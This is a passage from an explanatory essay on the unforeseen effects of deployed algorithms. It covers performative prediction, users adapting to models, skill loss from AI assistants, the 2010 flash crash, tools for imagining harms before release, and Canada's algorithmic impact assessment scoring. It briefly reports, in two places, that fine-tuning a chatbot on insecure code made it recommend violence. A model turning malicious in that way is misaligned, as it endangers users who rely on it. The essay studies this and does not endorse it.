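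All of this assumes that discovered and reported crimes track the true crime rate. If officers record minor offences in one district and ignore them in the other, the filter will preserve the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the policing model, the algorithm changes which crimes get recorded but not how much crime there is. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting from 1928 onwards, including a 1948 article by Merton, who had written about unanticipated consequences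 in 1936.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the new data, which changes people's behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues ask when this process settles down. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people respond to that model, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) for the penalty the model incurs for its error on a case *Z*. A model θ* is performatively stable if

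θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ*).

In words, no other model fits the data better than the model that gave rise to the data, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the penalty curves upwards around the best model, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the penalty can change as the model or the data change. Roughly, retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the penalty curves. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

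A one-line example shows both cases. A bank predicts a single number θ, the percentage of its borrowers who will default, and sets interest rates accordingly. The percentage who actually default is 10 + εθ. When the bank retrains, it adopts the latest figure as its new prediction:

θ(next) = 10 + εθ(now).

If ε = 0.5 and the bank starts by predicting 10%, its later predictions are 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If ε = 1, the predictions are 20%, 30%, 40% and so on, and no stable value exists. If ε = 1.5, they are 25%, 47.5% and 81.25%, and soon every borrower defaults. The equation then has a solution at −20, but retraining moves the predictions away from it. With squared error as the penalty, γ and β are equal, so the general condition gives the same limit, ε < 1.

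Borrowers should worry about the stable case too. When the bank predicts 20%, its predictions are exactly right, and an accuracy check would find nothing wrong. Yet twice as many people default as would if the bank predicted zero and charged accordingly. A stable model accurately predicts the outcomes it helps produce, but those outcomes may still be bad.

Cut-offs, such as the two in the hospital risk score, cause a different problem, because a tiny change in a score can flip a decision. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act on whether a score passes a threshold.

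None of this shows up in held-out data, because people generated that data in response to an earlier model or to no model. The value of ε depends on how borrowers behave, and Perdomo and colleagues expect that whoever deploys the model generally won't know how the data will change in response.

### Users who adapt

People also respond deliberately. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who want a low risk score and can alter their records, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. Each applicant does best by shifting each feature in proportion to the weight the model gives it, so the features the bank relies on most change the most. In the simulation, this improves applicants' scores without making them more likely to repay.

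Safeguards can provoke the same kind of response. In 2012 Instagram restricted searches for content about self-harm and eating disorders. People who promoted such content adapted and gained popularity, according to *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022).

Users who aren't trying to beat a system can still rely on it too much or too little, and the model's score when tested alone doesn't predict either problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. In other experiments, clinicians relied on AI too heavily. Readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

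Over a longer period, users may lose skills or never acquire them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. Sánchez considers this suggestive but not proof, because other changes over the same period could have caused the drop.

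A Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.) Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between the first and last disappeared after adjustment for the mix of patients. The trial doesn't rule out some loss of skill, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%. The direction of the effect may also vary. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy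 training*, found that trainees taught with AI later did better on their own, though the study included only six doctors.

Short-term effects are clearer from randomised experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people about a dozen fraction problems, with or without a GPT-5 assistant, and then three more without help. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% in the control group. Part of that gap arose because the researchers' screening removed more weak participants from the control group. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this problem, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

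Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores, but the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. A fifteen-minute session is also too short to show lasting loss of skill. The lower scores probably reflect a lack of practice and some reluctance to go back to working unaided.

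The effect of an AI assistant seems to depend heavily on how people use it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A tutor designed to make students engage with the problem raised practice scores by 127% and did no harm on the exam. Anyone who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools helped students learn.

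Skill loss can also weaken a safeguard by making people worse at catching an algorithm's mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and the assistant saved no significant time. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the gap was largest on debugging questions. Debugging is the skill programmers most need when checking code written by AI.

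David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, describe a longer sequence they call a "pattern of reverberations". *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) applies it to AI that writes code. The tool gives programmers a new ability, so managers expect more from them. It also causes new problems, such as code that looks right but handles errors badly. Programmers cope by making private rules, such as never letting the tool change the login system. The tool's designers did not plan for these workarounds, and managers rarely know about them, so everything appears to run smoothly from a distance. Eventually something happens that the workarounds don't cover, and the company blames the programmer who should have caught it in review.

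Allspaw constructed this case as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often the pattern occurs. But it suggests a reason to distrust an absence of failures after release, which may mean that the tool is safe or that its users are working hard to make up for its faults.

### Algorithms that respond to each other

Deployed algorithms may respond to one another. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a large system of agents can develop faults such as deadlock, where each agent waits for another to act, even if every agent is safe on its own.

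In an early example from financial markets, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% on 6 May 2010, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Earlier that afternoon a trader had started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators found that the trader's algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time".

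The rule makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, were buying them and reselling them to each other. According to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds, about 49% of the total volume, while buying only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 trades call for about 2,400 further sales in the next minute. The algorithm's sales therefore helped create the volume that made it sell faster.

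A test on recorded market data would have missed this, because recorded volume does not respond to new sales. It is less certain how much the loop contributed to the crash. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, says there was "no one culprit" and that bad economic news from Europe had made the markets nervous all day. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the findings did not convince everyone in the trade, and suggests the rapid reselling may be a red herring.

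*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment with language models instead of trading programs. Seven agents compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for cars. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back, without knowing its capacity. A small language model forecasts demand from recent rounds, and a separate rule determines how far the agent follows the forecast or does the opposite. In the more sophisticated versions, the models differ, the rule adapts to past rewards, and agents can form groups.

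When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Individual agents could still do well, with those in groups that followed the forecasts winning 84.2% of the time. When there was room for most of the agents, overload fell almost to zero. The simplest population did best when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and the sophisticated ones did best above that level. Johnson concludes that seven cars sharing two chargers should run identical, cheap software, while seven sharing five should run diverse software that learns.

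The comparison favors the simplest agents, because they were given the right probability of trying to use the resource (capacity divided by the number of agents) and the others were not. When the resource has room for one agent, this probability leads to overload in only about 26% of rounds. Johnson also wrote the mechanism that produced the groups, and the models were tiny by current standards. However, Johnson cites a similar experiment in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones. The results still show that the same agents can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, which no test of a single agent would measure.

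Conversation between agents also has collective effects. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), groups of language-model agents discussed a question over eight rounds and ended up holding weak opinions, splitting into opposing camps, or agreeing.

### Harms without an event

The flash crash was obvious, but other effects are small for each person and build up over months or years, so there is no incident to investigate. If the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study was real, doctors missed an adenoma in about six more patients out of every hundred. No single examination would have revealed this, because even before AI, about 72 in every hundred found no adenoma. A hospital would need roughly 800 examinations by one doctor before the change and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, but nine of the 13 Norwegian doctors did fewer than 120 in each phase.

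The available data make such effects even harder to see. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that records of AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while experiments measure learning in about a thousand people at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) partly addresses this gap by following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contest rosters. This fits the idea that some people use AI to support their practice while others use it as a substitute, although the study cannot show whether the habit or the slower progress came first.

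Diffuse effects also tend to have several causes. Matias and Wright point out that it is hard to isolate the role of algorithms in political polarisation, because polarisation in the United States is older than the algorithms, and politicians and media companies help to sustain it. Comparison will become more difficult as the number of people who don't use the technology shrinks. (Methods for detecting slow harms belong to monitoring after release.)

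### Which of these effects can be predicted

An effect is predictable in kind if a careful person could have said before release that something like it would happen, and predictable in size if they could also have said roughly how large it would be.

| Effect | Predictable in kind? | Predictable in size? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload when agents share a resource | Yes | Roughly, if the agents resemble those already tested |
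| Extra sales under the 9% rule | Yes | Yes for the sales, no for the fall in prices |
| Skewed patrols | Yes | Only with the true crime rates, which the software is supposed to estimate |
| Defaults caused by predictions of default | Yes | Only if someone has measured ε |
| Loss of skill | Yes, as a risk | No |
| Users' workarounds and their responses to new safeguards | Only in the sense that people will adapt somehow | No |

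Most of the effects are predictable in kind but not in size. Skill loss is typical. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey of health-care workers in which 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Yet the size of the fall in the Polish study, six percentage points, surprised even the researchers who ran it. Two of them told GI & Hepatology News, "We thought there might be a small effect".

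Effects that are predictable in neither respect may always be hard to anticipate. Matias and Wright say that nobody can yet reliably predict how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour will interact, and they cite scholars who doubt that general knowledge of how to change such algorithms' behaviour is possible. Instagram's staff could have guessed that people promoting self-harm would look for a way around the search restrictions, but would have found it much harder to guess that the restrictions would make those people more popular.

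## Imagining harms before release

Most side effects that arise through use are predictable in kind, so developers could at least list them before release. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* uses Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failures of imagination" for the usual obstacle to doing this, and criticizes researchers for concentrating on a few harms that suggest an algorithmic fix. To look further, developers can use analogies, invented stories, conversations with the people affected, records of past incidents, and lists of harms written by language models.

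### Analogies, stories and conversations

The simplest method is to find an earlier technology that resembles the new one and ask what went wrong with it. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that an analogy is only as strong as the relevant similarities between the two cases. For example, mice resemble people in some ways, so biologists test treatments on them, but the resemblance is limited enough that they then test the treatments on people. People also choose analogies that suit their interests, so Andrews recommends collecting several from different stakeholders.

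Andrews describes two other methods. Interpolation means asking how people's habits will change when a new tool replaces an old one. Andrews cites a computerised system for ordering treatment that was supposed to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose after it was introduced because it did not work as expected in real conditions. Projection means modelling a whole system, as economists do when they estimate how robots affect wages. It can estimate the size of an effect, which an analogy rarely can, but it requires a model of how people will respond.

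In design fiction, developers invent a future in which people use the technology and describe its social and political effects. Value-sensitive design is more methodical. Developers list everyone the system will affect, directly or indirectly, write down the benefits and harms for each, match these to values such as privacy, and look for conflicts. Developers can also use packs of cards with questions, such as what difficulties the system would face in other countries. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, note that design fiction can exaggerate and that people have often assumed such methods work. The methods also depend on what the team already knows. For example, a card about other countries would have helped the makers of the robot vacuum cleaner only if one of them knew that many South Koreans sleep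 on the floor.

That is a reason to ask the people affected, in focus groups or by designing the system with them. *ECHO*, by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, cites research suggesting that experts may consider too narrow a range of harms, and that laypeople may mention everyday consequences that experts overlook. Andrews mentions that Amish communities go further and deliberate before members may adopt a new technology. But affected people can help only if somebody tells them what the system predicts, as the hospital risk score showed.

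### Tools that suggest harms

Several research groups have built software that suggests possible harms. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) based theirs, *AHA!*, on a grid called an ethical matrix, which ethicists first used for biotechnology in food production. The user describes a planned system, and the language model GPT-3 proposes the stakeholders, who form the rows. The columns are sixteen kinds of error. For each cell, AHA! writes a short scenario in the second person. The columns differ in whether the system wrongly flags or wrongly misses something, whether it does so once or repeatedly, whether the error is egregious, and whether the scenario's text suggests a particular harm. In one scenario about a hiring system, the reader imagines being a qualified applicant whom the system has rejected. The scenario ends with "you may be harmed because", and crowd workers and GPT-3 complete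 the sentence. Developers then review the answers.

AHA!'s columns are all errors in the output, while ECHO's are five sources of bias: unrepresentative data, poor proxies, design choices that raise the error rate for some groups, unsuitable tests, and use in a setting the system was not designed for. For each source and stakeholder, people and a language model label a scenario with the harms that would follow. Tantalaki and colleagues tried this for disease diagnosis and hiring, and found that the links between biases and harms depended on the setting. The grid records predicted harms, which may differ from the actual ones. Still, a column for poor proxies might have led the makers of the hospital risk score to think about patients whose bills understate their needs.

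Other tools start from past harms. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built *BLIP*, which collects articles from four technology publications. A program first discards articles whose titles don't suggest harm. GPT-3.5 then checks the rest, summarises the undesirable consequence in each, and assigns it to one of ten areas of life, such as health or politics. For social media, voice assistants and virtual reality, this process reduced 42,405 articles to 2,616, which users browse as cards. The researchers judged 42 of 50 sampled summaries accurate, but GPT-3.5 chose the same area of life as they did only 38% of the time.

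*RiskLens*, by Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), looks for the past incidents most relevant to a particular product. GPT-4o reads the product's description and assigns it a value on each of eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. It does the same for 2,034 recorded incidents. Each incident then gets a score:

score = σ(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β₉*s* + *b*).

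Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't, and *s* measures how similar their descriptions are. The program learns the weights β and the constant *b* from examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Of the eight features, type of technology counts most (weight 1.18) and how users interact with the product counts least (0.49). The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a scenario showing how something similar might happen with the new product. For a digital wallet, RiskLens retrieved a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations, while a search based only on similar wording retrieved a dispute about the images Adobe had used to train its software.

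*Farsight*, by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), combines both approaches. It runs inside the software in which people write prompts for new AI applications. A symbol warns of possible risks, and clicking it shows news reports of incidents involving similar applications. A language model generates ways people might use or misuse the application, then the people each use would affect, then the harms to them. These appear in a branching diagram that the user can edit. For a program that detects abusive text, one use it generated was screening job applicants in personnel departments. One participant then realised that the program might reject more people from under-represented groups and so damage the company's efforts to hire them.

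The instructions given to a language model also affect how useful its suggested risks are. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes a prompt for GPT-4.1 to name one risk in under ten words. The prompt's example of a bad answer is "Creates bias in the system", and its example of a good one is "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". Only the second is specific enough for a developer to check.

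### What the evaluations measured

| Tool | Who took part | Comparison | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AHA! | 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 | Crowd alone, GPT-3 alone, or both | In the hiring case, 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder from the crowd, 10.9 from GPT-3, 13.6 from both |
| BLIP | 9 computer scientists | Memory, then an online search, then BLIP | 6.1 consequences from memory, 3.9 more from searching, 7.0 more with BLIP |
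| Farsight | 42 Google staff | A written guide to imagining harms | 2.4 more harms listed unaided after using Farsight than before, 0.1 fewer after using the guide |
| RiskLens | GPT-4o as judge | A search for similar wording | GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's incident in 86.2% of 246 pairs |

The AHA! result is partly arithmetic, because combining two lists cannot reduce the number of kinds of harm, and the combined list had about twice as many answers as either source alone. A fairer test would have compared the combined list with an equally long list from one source. The researchers classified only 7% of the 4,113 answers as meaningless or harmless. But telling people that an error happened repeatedly made no significant difference to the kinds of harm they imagined. The researchers suggest that their wording was too subtle ("posts" instead of "a post"). If this finding holds, it is a serious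 weakness, because harms that build up slowly are also hard to detect after release.

Every BLIP participant used the tool last, and the effect of that order is unclear. They had already used up their easiest ideas, but they had also practised. BLIP also gave them ready-made consequences to write down, and they spent longer using it. Per minute, they listed 0.81 consequences from memory, 0.47 by searching and 0.67 with BLIP. The gain in variety is more persuasive. One participant, who had written more than five papers on social media and mental health, stuck to health risks until BLIP showed them consequences involving privacy, bots and freedom of speech. In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP to find an average of 7.7 articles relevant to their own projects in about 13 minutes, though only three said they would use it for future projects.

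The evidence is strongest for Farsight, because the researchers assigned people to tools at random and then tested them without any tool. Each participant spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser, practised on another application with one of the tools, and then spent ten minutes listing those of an article summariser. A simpler version of Farsight produced a gain of 3.0 harms, at least as good as the full version. The final test came immediately after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

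Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the harms participants suggested. Seven raters, including four of the study's authors, scored how likely and how severe the harms were, and found no significant change with any tool. But the raters barely agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Because the ratings were so noisy, the tools could have made people's ideas better or worse without the study detecting it.

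RiskLens learned from GPT-4o's judgements of relevance, and GPT-4o then judged the results. The 86.2% may therefore show mainly that RiskLens had learned GPT-4o's preferences. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. Twenty-one users also rated their plans for assessing risk more highly after using the tool, but there was no control group, so the extra time they spent thinking may explain the improvement.

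Tang and colleagues also ran a "future holdout" test, in which they trained RiskLens on products and incidents up to October 2024 and then had it suggest incidents for 150 products from the following twenty months. GPT-4o preferred its suggestions 85.3% of the time. This shows that the suggestions still looked relevant to newer products, but not that any of those products went on to cause the harms.

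None of these evaluations checked whether the imagined harms came true. Most measured how many harms people listed or how varied they were. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, which trains language models on news about harm from AI, scores their output on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. Plausibility is a poor guide to the most surprising harms. Before 2025, few raters would have found it plausible that training a chatbot on insecure code would make it recommend violence.

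*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closer to comparing anticipated harms with events, by applying the same labels to the harms companies mention in their risk disclosures and to 1,901 recorded incidents. But matching kinds of harm across many companies does not test anyone's forecast for a particular product. For that, researchers would have to record the harms a team listed before release and follow the product for years. They would also have to count the listed harms that never happened, because a long enough list will include almost anything.

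### Why researchers seldom look ahead

These tools only help people who use them. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen some from their own work, but none proactively considered them as part of their research. Ten said they spent too little time on this, and four said they spent none. They mostly thought about consequences when a grant application or conference required a statement, or after something had gone wrong. One team put a demonstration online expecting few visitors, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

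The interviewees said they had no established method for anticipating harms and that academic careers reward fast publication. Some relied on university ethics boards, although US rules bar those boards from reviewing a project's effects on society. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would bother to misuse a prototype. Students expected their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

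None of them routinely looked ahead, but there were exceptions. One student recalled a supervisor turning down an idea because of its possible harmful uses. The Farsight team found something similar in industry when it interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it said so.

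Researchers can name harms when asked. In *Researchers' Concerns on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Jantunen, Meyes and colleagues (2024) gave 33 AI researchers from universities in Germany and Finland five stories about fictional systems and asked "What could go wrong?", deliberately without stressing ethics. The stories were about a self-driving car, a hiring algorithm, a pharmacy's chatbot, home monitoring of a man with Alzheimer's disease, and a film finished with deepfakes of an actress in a coma. In 161 answers, the researchers raised physical harm 47 times, human rights 39 times, unfairness 38 times and loss of privacy 34 times, but financial harm only 7 times. Of the 33, 25 had spent little or no time on the societal effects of AI in their own research.

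Jantunen and colleagues conclude that researchers are well attuned to such effects. The evidence is limited, because the stories contained well-known problems, such as a chatbot that did not make clear it was a machine, and no group from outside the field answered the same questions. The survey shows that researchers recognise familiar harms, but it did not test whether they can predict new ones. Together with the interviews, it suggests that many foreseeable harms are missed because nobody asks what harm a system might do.

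### Is unforeseen harm blameless?

When a deployed algorithm does unexpected harm, its makers may argue as follows:

- P1: Nobody expected the harm.
- P2: Nobody could reasonably have expected it.
- P3: People are not to blame for what they could not reasonably have expected.
- Conclusion: Nobody is to blame.

The conclusion follows from P2 and P3 alone. P1 is only weak evidence for P2, because people rarely expect a harm they have not looked for. Someone who says "nobody saw it coming" asserts P1 and leaves the listener to assume P2.

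Bliss and colleagues challenge P2 by charging that many harms are "willfully unforeseen". Andrews makes a related point about what futurists call "predictable surprises", which occur when people fail to notice what matters, to track trends or to commit resources in time.

"Willfully" covers two kinds of conduct. Some people suspect a harm and avoid finding out more, while others never look because nobody rewards them for looking. Most of the computer scientists in the interviews seem to belong to the second group. One interviewee, who is harder to place, had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. This researcher had not anticipated that result, but remarked that "that is kind of why they were funding us".

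The distinction affects how much blame people deserve, but P2 is false in both cases if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the harm. A student who never learned to ask about consequences has some excuse. Part of the blame then moves to the supervisors, universities and companies that decided what to teach and reward, so it doesn't follow that nobody is to blame.

Defenders of P2 can reply that critics already know what happened. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. The AHA! experiment, for example, produced about 820 answers for each system, many of them overlapping. If one of the harms listed later occurred, a critic could point to it, but the developer could point to hundreds of others that never happened. The Farsight raters, who all had experience with responsible AI, could not agree on which harms were likely.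 So even if somebody could have named a harm, it doesn't follow that a reasonable developer would have acted on it.

This reply works best for teams that looked carefully and still missed the harm. It is weaker when there was evidence before the outcome, such as a warning in a risk register that nobody followed up. It also fails when a simple check would have revealed the harm, however unlikely it seemed, as comparing scores with diagnoses would have done for the hospital risk score. A good deal of checking is reasonable even from the company's own point of view, because correcting a software error after release costs thirty times as much as correcting it during design, according to a 2002 US government report cited by Bliss and colleagues.

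In doubtful cases, investigators could reduce hindsight bias by describing the pre-release system to people who don't know what happened and counting how many name the harm. The "What could go wrong?" survey already takes this form, but with invented systems. If most people named the harm, P2 would be hard to defend. If hardly anyone did, that would support P2, unless a routine check would have found the harm anyway.

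Developers sometimes can't foresee a harm. Researchers discovered by accident that training a model on insecure code could make it malicious, and a developer who had caused the same effect in 2023 could hardly have expected it. A developer who caused it today could not call it unforeseeable, because the effect is now well known.

P3 is also open to doubt. Developers who cannot name a particular harm may still know that some harm is likely, and that certain precautions limit many kinds of harm. In an example from Bliss and colleagues, a service that collects personal information only from users who opt in will lose less of it in a breach, even if nobody foresaw how the attackers would get in. A company that collected everything by default might have been unable to foresee the attack and still be to blame for how much the attackers took.

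## Impact assessments and what they achieve

The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed thought about harm mostly when a grant application or a conference required a statement on it. Requiring impact assessments puts similar pressure on the people who develop or operate deployed systems. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect and how, which its developer or operator usually carries out before deployment. Canada's federal government requires one for many of its own systems, and the European Union will soon require something similar.

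Impact assessments come from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, a federal agency planning a major project such as a dam must first describe the project's likely environmental effects and the alternatives. Agencies have traditionally published a draft and taken public comments, and people who think a study inadequate can sue. But the duty is only procedural, so an agency that has honestly described the damage a project would do may still go ahead with it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

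In 2018 Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, writing for the AI Now Institute, adapted this procedure to algorithms used by public agencies. In their version, an agency assesses each system for fairness and bias, publishes the assessment before buying the system, and invites comments. It also gives outside researchers access and lets people challenge decisions. The comments and the outside researchers matter most for unforeseen effects, because they can supply knowledge that the agency lacks.

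### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's scheme covers federal departments that use a system to make an administrative decision about someone, or to help an official make one. It does not cover private companies. The government launched it in 2019, and all new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions include whether the algorithm will keep learning in use, how long a decision's effects last, and whether officials can reverse them. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and ways to appeal. A department answers the questions at the start of the design phase, and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers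 match the system it built. It then publishes the second set of answers.

Let *R* be the total for the risk questions, with a maximum of 169, and *M* the total for the mitigation questions, with a maximum of 77. The final score *S* is

*S* = *R* if *M* is below 80% of its maximum,

*S* = 0.85*R* if *M* is 80% of its maximum or more.

The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels: Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%), Level III (51% to 75%), or Level IV (above 75%). The level determines many of the department's duties. The table lists some of these duties, taken from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

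| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and an account of how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and a course | Documentation, repeated courses and a check on completion |
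| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Departments can also meet the review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At every level, they must also test the data and model for unintended biases before launch, consult their lawyers, monitor outcomes, and tell people how to challenge a decision. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, so some current duties are stricter than those in the table.

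The scoring rule has some odd consequences. A department needs a mitigation score of 62 to get the 15% deduction, and a score of 61 earns none of it. The consultation questions are worth at most 10 of the 77 points, so a department could score nothing on them and still get the deduction. The impact and decision questions together are worth only 60 of the 169 risk points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them, and no points anywhere else, would score 36% and land in Level II, officially "moderate impact". Real systems will score some points in the other areas, but the total reflects how complicated a project is as well as how badly it could hurt someone.

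### Scoring a benefits-fraud system

Suppose a department that pays unemployment benefits trains a model on past investigations to help it catch false claims. The model gives every new claim a fraud score. Officers investigate the highest-scoring claims, and the department suspends payment on those claims in the meantime. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, so it applies here even if an officer makes every decision.

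The maximums in this table are the official ones. The scores are invented, but they are plausible for such a system.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Score | Main reason for the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 | Many claimants are poor or disabled |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 | An outside company built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 | It keeps learning and is hard to explain |
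| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 | It affects access to a benefit |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 | A wrongly suspended claimant may miss the rent |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 | It uses personal information from several sources |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 | |

A score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III, where a person must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the system. If the department earns 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system moves to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the department could then suspend payments without a human decision. The mitigation measures might make the system safer overall, but if they are mostly privacy safeguards and audit records, they would not stop it from suspending the wrong person's payments.

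The instructions for unanswered questions are more worrying. Officials who don't know an answer should "select the lowest score option". For mitigation questions this is cautious, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't describe. For risk questions it can understate the risk. Suppose the team has never checked how well the model performs for different groups of claimants, or how long a wrongful suspension affects a family, and these gaps take 12 points off the score. The total is then 84, just under 50%, which puts the system in Level II before any deduction. A team can therefore end up with more duties because it looked for a risk and found it.

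The system's most likely fault is a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. If officers used to concentrate on seasonal workers, they will have found fraud mostly among them, and the model will keep sending officers back to them. The questionnaire covers related topics, including whether the algorithm learns in use and what the department has done about bias. A team that knows about feedback loops would probably recognise the risk from these questions, but another team could answer the whole questionnaire truthfully and miss it.

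The separate duty to test for bias might not help either, because nobody knows which of the uninvestigated claims were false. Investigating a small random sample of claims would provide that information, but someone would have to think of doing it.

### What European law treats as foreseeable

The European Union's AI Act relies more on a legal standard than on scores. Its *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk.

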